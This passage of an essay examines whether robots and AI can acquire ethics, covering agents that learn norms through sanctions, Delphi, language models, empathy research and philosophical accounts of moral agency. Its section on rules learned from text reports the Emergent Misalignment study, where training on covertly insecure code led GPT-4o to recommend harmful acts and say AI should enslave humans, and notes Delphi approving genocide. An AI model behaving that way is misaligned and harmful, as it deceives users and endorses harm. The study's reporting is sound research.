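Learning agents can also acquire norms without an ethicist describing the cases. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), simulated agents learn from seeing one another punished.

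In one of their games, agents eat berries and can replant bushes as red, green or blue. Berries of a colour grow faster the more bushes there are of that colour, so everyone does best if they all plant the same one. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can see roughly what it has been doing. Agents can zap each other with a beam that freezes the target for a while, and a second zap soon afterwards takes 10 points from it.

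The agents learn as follows:

1. Each agent receives a record of every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, with an image of the scene and whether it did.
2. From these records, the agent trains a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what it sees.
3. The agent earns a small reward for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment, and loses twice as much for zapping when it doesn't.
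4. Otherwise it learns from its own berries and penalties.

Groups of these agents were better than groups of ordinary learners at settling on one colour, and they earned more on average, even after subtracting what they lost from being zapped. They did not zap each other less, so the benefit must have come from whom they zapped. Agents that saw only the punishments near them also did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with the full record.

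These norms came from images and experience, so they match Pitti's idea more closely than GenEth's principles do. They use a category, although a very simple one such as "grey agents", and they apply to every agent in the game. But Vinitsky and colleagues built in the motive to punish in line with the group. Some groups also settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because a few early accidents grew into a norm. The agents had no way to notice that another colour would be better for everyone and change the rule for that reason.

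The norms were also fragile. The group's earnings rose quickly and then fell unless the researchers stopped the classifier from learning after a while. They are not sure why, but one possible reason is that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifier got no more examples of it and stopped labelling it as wrong. A hospital robot could similarly lose the ability to recognise violations of rules that the staff never break.

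Even pointless rules can help agents learn useful ones. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster and colleagues gave agents a taboo against a harmless berry as well as one against a poisonous berry. The extra taboo gave them more practice at punishing, and they learned to enforce and obey the useful taboo more reliably. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) reports that simulated groups with many silly, undemanding rules were less likely to collapse when their members suddenly lost confidence that others would punish violations. Members could see others enforcing the trivial rules, which was evidence that they would enforce the important ones too.

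A robot that learns only from punishment cannot tell which rules are silly. It may see one nurse scolded for wearing the wrong lanyard and another for leaving a patient on the floor, and the scolding may sound much the same. Shared distress could help the robot tell these rules apart, since only leaving the patient on the floor hurts anybody.

### Rules learned from text

Language models learn moral rules without a body, pain or a caregiver. Delphi, an early example, was trained to predict people's moral verdicts. In its makers' 2021 tests, human raters accepted more than 90 per cent of its answers. It could handle some cases that call for exceptions. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save your child okay, and killing one to please your child wrong. It also labelled exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong.

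Delphi's failures were as striking. When its makers put it online, people found that it would approve of genocide if the genocide made everybody happy. Apparently a cheerful phrase at the end could outweigh almost anything before it. Delphi didn't derive its verdicts from any stated rule, so a user could not tell whether it had a general idea of harm or had just learned how certain words tend to affect people's judgments. The full study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, when Delphi was already well behind the general-purpose models.

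Current language models rarely make such crude mistakes. A model can state a rule about promises, explain why it matters, list exceptions, and apply it to a sleeping patient and his daughter. It could also explain why a lanyard matters less than a patient on the floor. These models do much better than any robot that has learned through imitation or empathy on the test of holding a general rule, and on much of the test of giving reasons.

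A model that can state a rule may not follow it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then a leading model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The examples contained no moral statements. Afterwards, the model sometimes recommended harmful or illegal acts and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on questions chosen to bring out this behaviour, while the original model never did.

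The size principle would lead us to expect the opposite result, since six thousand examples of one kind of bad conduct should make "write insecure code" far more probable than "behave badly in general". The model probably generalized so broadly because it had already learned from human writing that people who secretly sabotage others' work tend to be malicious in other ways. In the researchers' comparison, training on the same code did not have the broad effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the model picked up something about the intention behind the act.

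This is the clearest case of narrow experience changing a machine's general conduct, and the change was for the worse. It was only partial, since most of the model's answers to those questions were still acceptable. Engineers who train a hospital robot to conceal small mistakes so that patients stay calm should not assume that it will learn nothing else. Good habits might spread in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

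### What is left for the body to do

Language models are a serious problem for Pitti's 2018 claim that ethical behaviour in robots should be formulated at the level of sensing and moving "and not at a symbolic level". He also listed feed-forward deep networks among the old-fashioned methods. Deep networks trained on symbols have since learned general moral rules, and robots trained through their bodies have not. If he meant that a machine must learn such rules through its own body, he was wrong.

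Pitti could reply that the models borrowed their rules from people with bodies, whose writing records what it is like to be hurt or let down. This is true, and it may explain why models learn rules so well from text. But it shows only that someone in the rule's history needed a body, which doesn't mean the machine learning the rule needs one. Children also get most of their rules from people who learned them earlier.

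Even if a robot gets its rules from text, experience with a body might help it apply them. A hospital robot with a perfect rule against hurting patients still has to recognise when holding an arm a certain way is hurting the patient. People born without pain had plenty of verbal knowledge about injuries, but still underrated the pain of falls they saw. Engineers could test whether bodily experience helps a robot more than a large collection of videos and medical records.

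These examples make it harder for Asada to leave language out of his scenario. Children, GenEth and the language models all depended on people who put moral judgments into words, and the agents that used no words developed norms about colours. A robot at the end of Asada's scenario might comfort the patient whenever he woke up upset but still not understand that it had promised to phone his daughter.

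Pitti's own standard for understanding also suggests that robots would need language. He writes that we understand something perfectly only when we can explain it clearly to someone, and he wants robots to explain their decisions to the people who use them. A robot that had learned its ethics entirely through its senses and movements would have no language for explaining its decisions.

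## Is empathy necessary or sufficient for morality?

A machine can learn a moral rule from text or reprimands and still have no motive for following it. According to sentimentalism, an old school of moral philosophy, people's moral judgments come from their feelings, and some sentimentalists trace them to feelings that people share. If they are right, it makes sense for Asada to start his robot with shared feelings. But sharing feelings might not be enough to make the robot moral, and a robot that can't share them might still become moral another way.

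### Hume, Smith and the impartial spectator

David Hume gave the classic account of empathy's role in morality in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), though he called it "sympathy" and meant something close to affective empathy. In his description, which Jesse Prinz quotes in *Against Empathy* (2011), we notice the signs of a passion in someone's voice and gestures, infer the passion, and form such a lively idea of it that we begin to feel it. Hume thought this explains why we approve of generous people even when we gain nothing from them, since we share the pleasure of those who do.

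Hume also saw the difficulty that we sympathise more with people who are close to us or like us, yet approve equally of "the same moral qualities in China as in England". He answered that we correct for our own position by taking a general point of view, much as we know that a distant tower is not really small. He thought conversation pushes us to do this, because people who judged only from their own positions would constantly contradict one another.

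Hume's friend Adam Smith, the economist (not the modern psychologist whom Asada cites), took the correction further in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man says some melancholy things about it and sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. He feels too little sympathy for it to be what restrains him. Smith thought the man consults an imagined "impartial spectator", from whose viewpoint he is one person among many.

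So the two most famous defenders of shared feeling both thought it needed correcting. Asada's robot has one ability that the correction requires, because at his sixth point it can observe itself, as Asada puts it, from another's perspective. But nothing in the model makes that perspective impartial, so the robot could just as well observe itself from the perspective of its own group.

Frans de Waal, whose Russian doll model of empathy Asada borrowed, also does not claim that empathy is all there is to morality. Apes console the losers of fights, and he regards this behaviour as a building block of human morality. But he thinks that judging conduct by standards that apply to everybody is probably unique to humans.

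### From crying to concern

The psychologist Martin Hoffman described how children might move from emotional contagion to concern for others, in much the same order as Asada does. Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry. Towards the end of the first year, children still confuse someone else's distress with their own. In one of Hoffman's examples, an 11-month-old girl saw another child fall and cry, then put her thumb in her mouth and buried her head in her mother's lap. A robot that rubbed its own knee when a child fell would similarly be confusing what happened to the child with what happened to itself.

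In their second year, children start trying to help, but they offer what they would want themselves. A boy might fetch his own mother to comfort a crying friend whose mother is already in the room. Later they learn that other people's needs differ from theirs. By late childhood they can feel for someone who is chronically ill or poor, even if that person seems cheerful at the moment.

Hoffman thought this required help, and he gave an important role to parents who explain to a child whom it has hurt and how. He also warned, as Prinz notes, that empathy favours people who are similar to us and people who are in front of us.

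### Kind and unfair

The best evidence that concern for others can motivate people comes from the psychologist Daniel Batson. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he argues that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. He says 35 years of experiments support this claim quite strongly.

In a 1981 experiment, Batson and colleagues had students watch a woman called Elaine, who was apparently receiving electric shocks and taking them badly. The students could offer to take the remaining shocks in her place. Some were free to leave after watching briefly, so they could escape their own distress without helping. Among these students, 2 of the 11 who had learned that Elaine's interests and values were unlike theirs offered to take her place, compared with 10 of the 11 who had learned that she was much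 like them.

People who feel concern often stay and help. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that a robot would relieve its shared distress by avoiding people who are suffering. But Prinz suggests that those who help may be moved by a mixture of expected guilt and expected reward. He thinks Batson ruled out each of these separately but not the two together.

The result is also worrying. Batson's team raised the students' concern for Elaine by telling them that she resembled them, and this worked extremely well. The students would presumably have left someone who did not resemble them to take the shocks.

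Batson directly tested the conflict between empathy and fairness in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who had a better claim to it. A third of those asked to listen objectively moved her, compared with almost three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

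In a companion experiment, participants assigned two other people to a pleasant or an unpleasant task. Those who felt empathy for one of the two were more likely to favour that person, even though they agreed with the other participants that this was less fair and less moral than an impartial method.

Batson calls this concern "empathy", but Asada and many others call it sympathy. So even a robot that had reached sympathy in Asada's scenario might give the only window bed to the patient whose story it had just heard.

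### Whose pain counts

Empathy also depends on group membership. Prinz cites a brain-imaging study by Xu and colleagues in which white and Chinese participants each showed more empathy for pain in their own group. A later study by Gutsell and Inzlicht found that white participants responded less to people of South Asian and African descent.

Brain activity alone does not show how people will treat each other. A 2010 experiment by Grit Hein and colleagues also measured whether people helped. Football fans in Zurich saw supporters of their own club or a rival club receive painful shocks, and could choose to take half the pain themselves. They did this more often for fans of their own club. When a rival was in pain, fans who thought badly of him tended to show activity in a brain region associated with reward, and they were less likely to help him. Fans seem to have responded to some rivals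 as if the coupling weight w in the food-sharing simulations were below zero.

The football fans showed much the same in-group feeling and schadenfreude as the robot at the last of Asada's seven points. It is therefore hard to see how a robot could become fair just by developing empathy more fully.

Empathy also distorts judgment in ways unrelated to group membership. According to Prinz, jurors give harsher sentences when victims are visibly emotional and lighter ones when defendants show regret. As with the stoical patient, people who show their feelings clearly get more consideration than people who don't, regardless of who is worse off.

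### The case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom draws on findings like these in *Against Empathy* (2016), where he compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. Suppose a faulty vaccine makes a child very ill. People who empathise with her may want to stop the vaccination programme, even if more children would die without it. Nobody can empathise with those children, because nobody knows who they would be. Bloom prefers compassion guided by reasoning about harms and benefits.

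Empathy also does not reliably increase with the number of victims. Prinz cites research in which people seemed to feel less empathy for two identifiable victims than for one. A robot that worked this way would care less about the patients in a hospital ward as their number grew.

One reply is that every moral emotion can mislead us, so empathy is no worse than anger or guilt. Prinz answers that we can direct anger at a kind of action, such as genocide, without picturing any particular victim, whereas empathy always connects two individuals. He also suggests that anger may be biased because empathy has already influenced it. That is possible, but he gives little evidence for it, and people can be selective about which atrocities make them angry.

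Empathy's defenders also compare it to a virtue such as courage, which people must practise and learn to use well. A doctor can learn to pay attention to patients she finds hard to like. This comparison is a good reason not to give up on empathy, but it implies that empathy needs guidance from something else.

I find the objection about compassion harder for Bloom to answer.

Batson's participants unfairly favoured Sheri because they felt compassion for her, so replacing shared feeling with compassion does not remove the bias. In Bloom's proposal, fairness must therefore come mostly from the reasoning.

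In a 2014 review, Jean Decety and Jason Cowell concluded that the relationship between empathy and morality is less straightforward than it looks. They distinguish sharing emotions, feeling concern and taking another's perspective, which affect moral behaviour in different ways. They suggest that researchers might do better to drop the word "empathy".

### Judging without empathy

Empathy might be necessary for morality even if it isn't sufficient. In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2021), Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio argue that moral decisions require empathy because nobody can judge a choice without understanding its effects on other people, and they describe all machines as psychopaths "by default".

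Gonier and colleagues imagine an AI that prevents human extinction by releasing a virus that sterilises half the population. Most people would object, and the researchers expect them to do so by thinking about how it would affect themselves, then their loved ones, then society. People may well react this way, but such reasoning gives strangers little protection, while the principle that nobody should be sterilised without consent protects everyone equally. Understanding effects on others also requires only cognitive empathy, which Gonier and colleagues themselves describe as the crucial minimum.

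Prinz argues that moral judgment does not require shared feeling. As a sentimentalist, he agrees with Hume that moral judgments consist of emotions, but he thinks these differ from the emotions that empathy would produce. If you rob someone, your victim may feel despair, while an onlooker who condemns you feels anger. People also disapprove of tax evasion without imagining anyone suffering, and classifying an act as stealing is often enough to make them angry.

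He also denies that children need empathy to learn morality. A child who hits someone may get shouted at, lose a privilege or fear losing her parents' love. All of this makes her feel bad about hitting, even if she ignores the victim. She also copies the adults' outrage and directs it at other children who hit.

The argument works well against the claim that every moral judgment begins with empathy, but it is less convincing about development. A child who has learned to feel bad about hitting, and to be angry with others who hit, may still not know what is wrong with it. She would then have trouble with a new kind of harm that nobody had yet punished. Prinz's critics also object that he sets the standard for moral competence rather low, since he asks only whether someone can acquire values, make judgments and act on them. *From ape empathy to human morality?* returns to the developmental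 question in response to arguments like his.

Decety and Cowell later proposed a different foundation for morality. According to UW-Green Bay's summary of their 2017 paper, infants first perceive possible harm to themselves and then apply that understanding to harm to others. Perspective-taking, attention and self-control turn this into adult moral judgment. This is close to Asada's idea of starting with pain, but a robot could be averse to harming people without sharing their feelings, or vice versa.

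### Psychopathy and autism

Philosophers have examined whether people who lack empathy also lack morality. Psychopaths seem to fit the theory that morality needs empathy, because they show little of either. Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that autistic people are a counterexample, because on her account they also lack empathy, yet many are conscientious. She concluded that they become moral through what she calls reverence for reason, a concern to find out what is right and do it. This would make them evidence for Immanuel Kant, who based morality on reason, and against Hume.

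Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, objects that psychopaths and autistic people do not lack the same thing. In one experiment she describes, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who did notice reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as other children. In another, autistic adults had trouble inferring people's feelings from photographs, but once they learned the right answer, they responded as strongly as other adults. The autistic writer Jim Sinclair describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

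Psychopaths show roughly the reverse pattern. In one study, 25 psychopaths inferred the thoughts of story characters as well as a comparison group did, but other research found that psychopaths had unusually weak bodily responses to signs of distress. They resemble the simulated possessor that could detect its partner's hunger but let the partner starve. Asada cites a similar contrast, in which low cognitive empathy and high affective empathy partly explain autism.

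Bollard's correction removes Kennett's best example of morality without shared feeling. But it doesn't prove that shared feeling is necessary, because psychopaths differ from other people in many ways. Prinz points out that they also feel unusually little fear and sadness, so punishment may teach them less.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners to pick out the acts on a list that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, which suggests that many psychopaths can tell right from wrong but don't much care. Harma Meffert and colleagues reported in 2013 that psychopathic offenders' brains responded weakly to other people's pain, but much more normally when the researchers told the offenders to empathise. At least some psychopaths may therefore be able to empathise but seldom do so.

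Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found in 2010 that weak brain responses to another's pain were associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, and not with autism. Alexithymia is common among autistic people, but many do not have it. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) adds that non-autistic people are often bad at empathising with autistic people. If so, what looks like a deficit in autistic people is partly a failure of the two groups to understand each other, much like the bias towards people who resemble us.

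Kennett's examples are still useful for thinking about motives. Sinclair once met someone who was sobbing hysterically, and eventually worked out that this person needed to be touched. Kennett takes this as a case of acting from duty. Bollard replies that Sinclair might equally have wanted to do what people normally do, or have felt for the person and wanted to comfort them. All three motives would produce the same behaviour here, but they would lead to help in different situations elsewhere. Someone who wants to do what is normal, for example, will not help where everybody else walks past.

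Bollard thinks empathy and duty can work together. She quotes Kant's remark that we have a duty "not to shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons" in order to avoid painful feelings. Kant valued those feelings because they help us notice who needs help. This seems about right for a robot that is tempted to avoid groaning patients. It can use its distress to find the patients who need help, while a commitment to helping keeps it from leaving them.

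*Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* interprets Kantian compassion as a way of thinking, grounded in a commitment to act for the good of others. It holds that feelings often accompany this compassion but are not strictly necessary. A robot that had this commitment and could reliably detect when others need help might do without shared feeling. Human cases don't settle this, because people who are committed to helping others nearly always feel something for them too.

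### Do babies prefer helpers?

Before he wrote against empathy, Bloom helped produce famous evidence that moral evaluation begins very early. In 2007, he, Kiley Hamlin and Karen Wynn showed babies a wooden character with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the babies were offered a choice between those two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

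According to Hoffman, six-month-old infants cannot yet tell another's distress from their own. If babies of that age already judge how one character treats another, some moral evaluation comes before affective empathy, and Asada's scenario leaves out an early part of moral development.

The result has not held up well. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a replication by 37 laboratories, which tested 1,018 infants aged about five to ten months and included 567 in the analysis. It found that 49 per cent preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. In a comparison condition where an object replaced the climber, 56 per cent preferred the character that pushed it up, which did not differ reliably from chance either.

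*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* then combined 181 results from 4,036 infants, covering several kinds of helpful and fair behaviour. On average, 64 per cent preferred the character that behaved well (95 per cent confidence interval 61 to 68). Larger studies found smaller effects, and live shows gave different results from films. If 64 per cent is correct, the chance that 26 or more of the original 28 infants would choose the helper was only about 1 in 2,000, so the first study almost certainly exaggerated the preference.

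Testing more babies may not resolve the disagreement. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, conclude from a decade of such projects that infant research has methodological problems that larger samples cannot fix. For now, roboticists should not assume that children start out with, or without, a preference for kindness that a robot would need to copy. Even if a baby reaches for a helpful toy, this does not show that the baby would help anyone.

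### People out of sight

Suppose a hospital robot has time for only one task. It can sit with a frightened man and spare him 20 minutes of distress, or take painkillers to three patients on another floor and spare them 15 minutes each. If it weights the distress of the man it can see at 0.5 and that of the patients it knows only from a list at 0.1, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 4.5, so it stays. If it weights everyone's distress at 0.5, staying is still worth 10 but going is worth 22.5, so it goes.

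To give equal weight to everyone's harm, the robot has to take harm it reads about in a list as seriously as harm it learns of from a groan. That requires knowledge of people it has never met, and a motive that this knowledge can trigger. Verbal knowledge of an injury does not guarantee the right response to it, as people who cannot feel pain show. The robot also needs a measure of harm that is separate from distress. Prinz gives the example of a drug addict who is euphoric after another dose. Someone who shared the addict's feelings would be happy, while someone concerned about the addict's welfare would worry.

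A robot that cares equally about everyone can still be unfair. If moving Sheri up the list helps her exactly as much as it hurts the child she displaces, a robot that weighs their feelings equally has no reason to refuse. If it helps her slightly more, the robot has a reason to move her, however long the other child has waited. To respect the order of the list, the robot needs some idea of what people are entitled to, and it can't get that from any weighting of their feelings.

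Hume's account of conversation suggests one way that a robot might learn to be impartial. If it cared for patients from several groups and had to justify its decisions to all of them, judgments that favoured one group would keep meeting objections from the others. It might then settle on judgments that people could accept from any position. Statistical learning could help it work out how widely such judgments apply. But this method works only for people who can object, so someone else has to tell the robot that unconscious patients and future patients also count.

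## Would a robot raised this way have ethics or only good behaviour?

Suppose a hospital robot has developed in the way Asada describes and has worked on a ward for five years. It loosens its grip when patients wince, sits with them when they are frightened, and favours no one. One night it turns away from a man sitting on the edge of his bed to answer another call, and he falls and breaks his hip. A nurse who had done this might lie awake over it, apologise to the family, and work differently afterwards. The robot will probably just lower its estimate of how long such patients can sit unattended. Philosophers disagree about whether this response lacks anything important.

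### Asada's two inferences

In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind*, Asada suggests a robot that relieves others' pain could be a moral agent and may also have a right to moral treatment. Either could be true without the other.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Luthra (2018), in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, gives three conditions that most scholars accept for holding someone responsible: they had control over the outcome, they knew enough to consider the consequences, and they acted freely. The fact that a robot relieves pain does not show that it meets any of these conditions. Some dogs will comfort a crying stranger, but people don't think a dog has neglected a duty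 if it doesn't. To show that the robot is a moral agent, Asada would have to explain why it helps.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between acting from principles of justice and merely acting in accordance with them. People who merely comply will stop when compliance no longer suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls was concerned with how reliably people stick to the principles when circumstances change, not with what their commitment feels like.

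The hospital could test this by letting the robot's battery run low, sending the nurses away, and no longer praising it, then seeing whether it still goes to a patient who groans. But the rule robot would pass a test like this too, since its force limit applies whoever is watching. Rawls also requires people to understand the principles and apply them to cases, which would be hard for Asada's robot because it has no language.

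There is a different problem with inferring that such a robot is owed moral treatment. For Rawls, a full member of society needs both a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning ends of their own that they want to pursue. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that an agent with only a sense of justice would have no ends that others could help or hinder, so nobody would need to justify their actions to it. A robot that exists only to relieve patients' pain may be close to such an agent, unless helping patients counts as an end of its own.

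Rawls thought people owe animals compassion but not justification, and people would owe the same to a robot that really felt pain. They would owe justification to any robot with Rawls's two capacities, a sense of justice and ends of its own, even if it felt nothing. But a robot's kindness to patients doesn't show that it has these capacities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that an AI system will develop them spontaneously. They expect that designers would have to aim for them deliberately, whereas Asada expects proto-morality to emerge.

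### Morality by degrees

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treat moral agency as a matter of degree. They place machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. A machine has "operational morality" if its designers foresaw the situations it would meet and decided what it should do. It has "functional morality" if it can pick out what matters morally in a situation and respond to it. Full moral agency lies further along both scales.

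By this standard the rule robot has operational morality, and the learner has some functional morality. The patient's fall would show that the learner's sensitivity needs improving. This approach is sensible for engineers because they can make progress without first settling what consciousness is. It leaves open whether such improvements could take a machine to the far end of the scales.

Balkenius and colleagues make the bolder claim that robots with seven competences would be "true moral agents" within the scope of their experience, because their judgments would come from their own valuations and not from copying people. The competences are values based in the robot's own body, development through interaction with others, social emotions, learning by observation, perceiving causes, learning the consequences of actions, and understanding others' goals.

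When such a robot sees one visitor hit another and hears the victim cry out, it can lower the value it gives to hitting, much as if it had hit someone itself. It can also lower its opinion of the attacker. But it might instead think less of the victim, and Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge that this happens too. They do not explain what would make the robot side with the victim.

The robot's emotions raise a similar problem. Balkenius and colleagues calculate the value of its emotional state after an event by subtracting the value of what it expected from the value of what happened. If the robot expects a scolding worth −3 and gets one worth −1, the result is +2, which is relief. A robot used to harsh nurses could therefore feel relieved after the patient's fall because they scolded it only mildly.

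Balkenius and colleagues consider the objection that their framework is too shallow, because it relies on the robot's direct experience and ignores questions about right and wrong. They reply that this is its strength, because a robot that has learned its moral behaviour from experience can recognise the same situations again, while one with explicit rules may not know when they apply. This is an advantage, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a robot can be excellent at recognising when someone gets hit and still draw the wrong conclusion about it.

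They admit that their robot would struggle to learn why a community finds it terrible to fly a flag upside down, because nobody cries out in pain and the offence depends on what the flag means. They also accept that the robot's morality would depend on where it spent its formative years, but say that it would still be moral. It would be, in the sense that someone raised in a cruel society has a morality, but that does not support their hope that users and the public could fully trust such robots.

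DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, is stricter and requires a moral agent to aim at the good, not just happen to do good things. She agrees that it also needs a body, learning and empathy, but thinks it can do without humanlike consciousness. She expects machines to aim at the good only if someone designs them to.

### Does it have to feel anything?

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that no machine without feelings can be a moral agent. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz says that a zombie would not be a moral agent even if it gave to charity and kept its promises. If you asked it to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, it would step off. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it would be responding to your reason.

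Her explanation is that we value things because we can feel. For a machine that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list with numbers attached. She also thinks such a machine can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a programmer might tell it not to make people cry, but vaccinating a child is right even though the child cries. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine will fail again in a case nobody anticipated.

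The argument about exceptions works best against machines that follow instructions. A robot that learned from many different patients might cope with new cases quite well, whether or not it felt anything. Véliz's main argument, however, applies both to machines that learn and to machines that are programmed, and it gives Asada some support. She requires only a sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of every kind of pain, so a robot that really felt pain would meet her most important condition, though it would also be able to suffer.

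Semler replies that moral agency requires four capacities, none of which depends on consciousness: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding them. She accepts that a robot without feelings would lack the part of the concept of pain that comes from knowing what pain feels like. But it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She argues that we use this outside view anyway when we think about someone else's pain.

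According to Semler, responding to moral reasons involves noticing what matters, counting it for or against an action, and being disposed to act differently if the reasons changed. The zombie could do all of this when it steps off your foot. Feelings help people respond to moral reasons quickly, but fear and self-interest also get in the way.

Semler has the better argument about what is possible. Véliz shows that caring and feeling go together in people, but this doesn't rule out a machine that responds to reasons in some other way. Semler's conclusion doesn't help Asada much, though. She describes a sophisticated robot that philosophers and engineers might one day build, and a robot could learn to comfort people without acquiring most of the four capacities she describes.

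Véliz also worries that if people blame the robot for the broken hip, they may excuse the managers who left it alone with thirty patients. She thinks punishing a machine that feels nothing would only be for show.

### A life in which wrongdoing matters

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks machines lack more than feelings. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If Adam stops treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly.

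Sparrow finds this foolish, although using an app to work out mortgage payments would be sensible. Anyone can do the mortgage calculation for you, but a moral decision remains yours even if you take advice, and any remorse will be about what you did. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow adds that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life of the person who gives it. The words "be careful" mean more coming from a nurse who once let a patient fall than they do printed on a tea towel.

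Sparrow concludes that machines cannot be moral because they have no life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could change. This is convincing for the app, but less clearly so for a robot that has spent years with the same people, remembers what it did to them, and has an expressive face. Sparrow says that a machine could come to count as a moral being only through its expressions and its place in our daily lives, and he suspects that by then it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. This leaves a small possibility that Asada's approach could produce a robot with ethics.

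But Sparrow also requires that we can tell real remorse from false. Engineers can easily give a robot a sorrowful face, so the face is weak evidence of remorse. We would have better evidence if the robot avoided the room where the man fell, told new staff about the fall unprompted, and checked on patients at the edge of the bed more often than its training required. Sparrow thinks that no amount of such behaviour could remove the doubt.

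### Judging by appearances

Mark Coeckelbergh thinks people who raise this doubt hold robots to a standard that we don't apply to each other. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), he points out that nobody inspects a colleague's mind before blaming them. We rely on how they appear to us and what we experience in dealing with them. He proposes treating robots the same way. If a robot appears to be an agent, people can ascribe "virtual" agency and responsibility to it, and respond with virtual blame. *Towards a social-relational approach* similarly proposes basing moral consideration for robots on how they appear within a relationship instead of on proven facts about their inner nature.

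Coeckelbergh is right that we could never blame anyone if we first had to prove that they were conscious. He doesn't think that just any appearance is enough, however. Courts also have to infer a defendant's state of mind from outward evidence, and they can do so well or badly.

However, we can judge people's feelings from their appearance partly because people are built alike. When a nurse looks stricken, we have good reason to think she feels roughly as we would. A robot may look stricken because an engineer chose that expression to reduce complaints from families. A hospital also has a practical reason to look past appearances, since two robots could apologise equally well and only one might then watch the next patient more carefully.

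### Where a value comes from and whether it is right

Even a robot with feelings, a life and a convincing face could have bad values. How it acquired a value does not show that the value is right. A nurse asked why she never lies to patients might answer that her grandmother brought her up that way, which explains why she holds the value but does not justify it. She would be giving a reason for it if she said that patients need to be able to rely on what she tells them.

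Judging a belief only by where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Someone may have learned from a criminal gang to keep promises, but keeping promises is still generally right. Respectable people have also taught their children terrible things. Sparrow mentions slavery as proof that most of a society can be wrong about ethics.

Balkenius and colleagues recognise the problem. They distinguish acting on what one thinks is right, which they expect a robot to learn, from acting in a way that is ultimately right, which philosophers still argue about. The same problem affects children and the top-down approach, since the engineers who write a robot's rules also learned their values somewhere.

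The origin of a value can still be a reason to distrust it. A robot raised on a ward where loud patients got better care would learn to favour them whether or not they needed more help, so its opinion that they should get better care would be little evidence that they should.

### Criticising one's upbringing

Defenders of a learned ethics can reply that people often come to reject what their parents taught them, and a robot might do the same. To do so, it would need several capacities that Asada's scenario doesn't provide.

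To have ethics, the robot would have to consider that its own habit might be mistaken. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes reflective agency, the ability to endorse one's own beliefs, desires and intentions, from rational agency, which adds the ability to assess them rationally. Asada's robot can eventually observe its own emotions, but it could notice that it prefers loud patients without asking whether that preference is justified.

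The robot would also have to understand reasons. Semler takes a list of the abilities this requires from the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. For example, a nurse might tell the robot that a quiet man with a broken rib is in as much pain as the woman shouting next door. If the robot understands why this matters, it should also check on a patient who is too confused to complain, whereas a robot that can only recite the explanation may not.

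Consistency alone doesn't determine how the robot should change. It could stop favouring loud patients by treating the quiet ones better, or by treating everybody badly. To choose between these, it needs another value, such as concern for patients' pain, which it presumably also learned. Using one learned value to correct another isn't viciously circular. Children who learn both fairness and prejudice at home can use one to challenge the other. But a robot that had learned only bad values would have little basis for correcting them, unless new experiences or other people's objections provided more.

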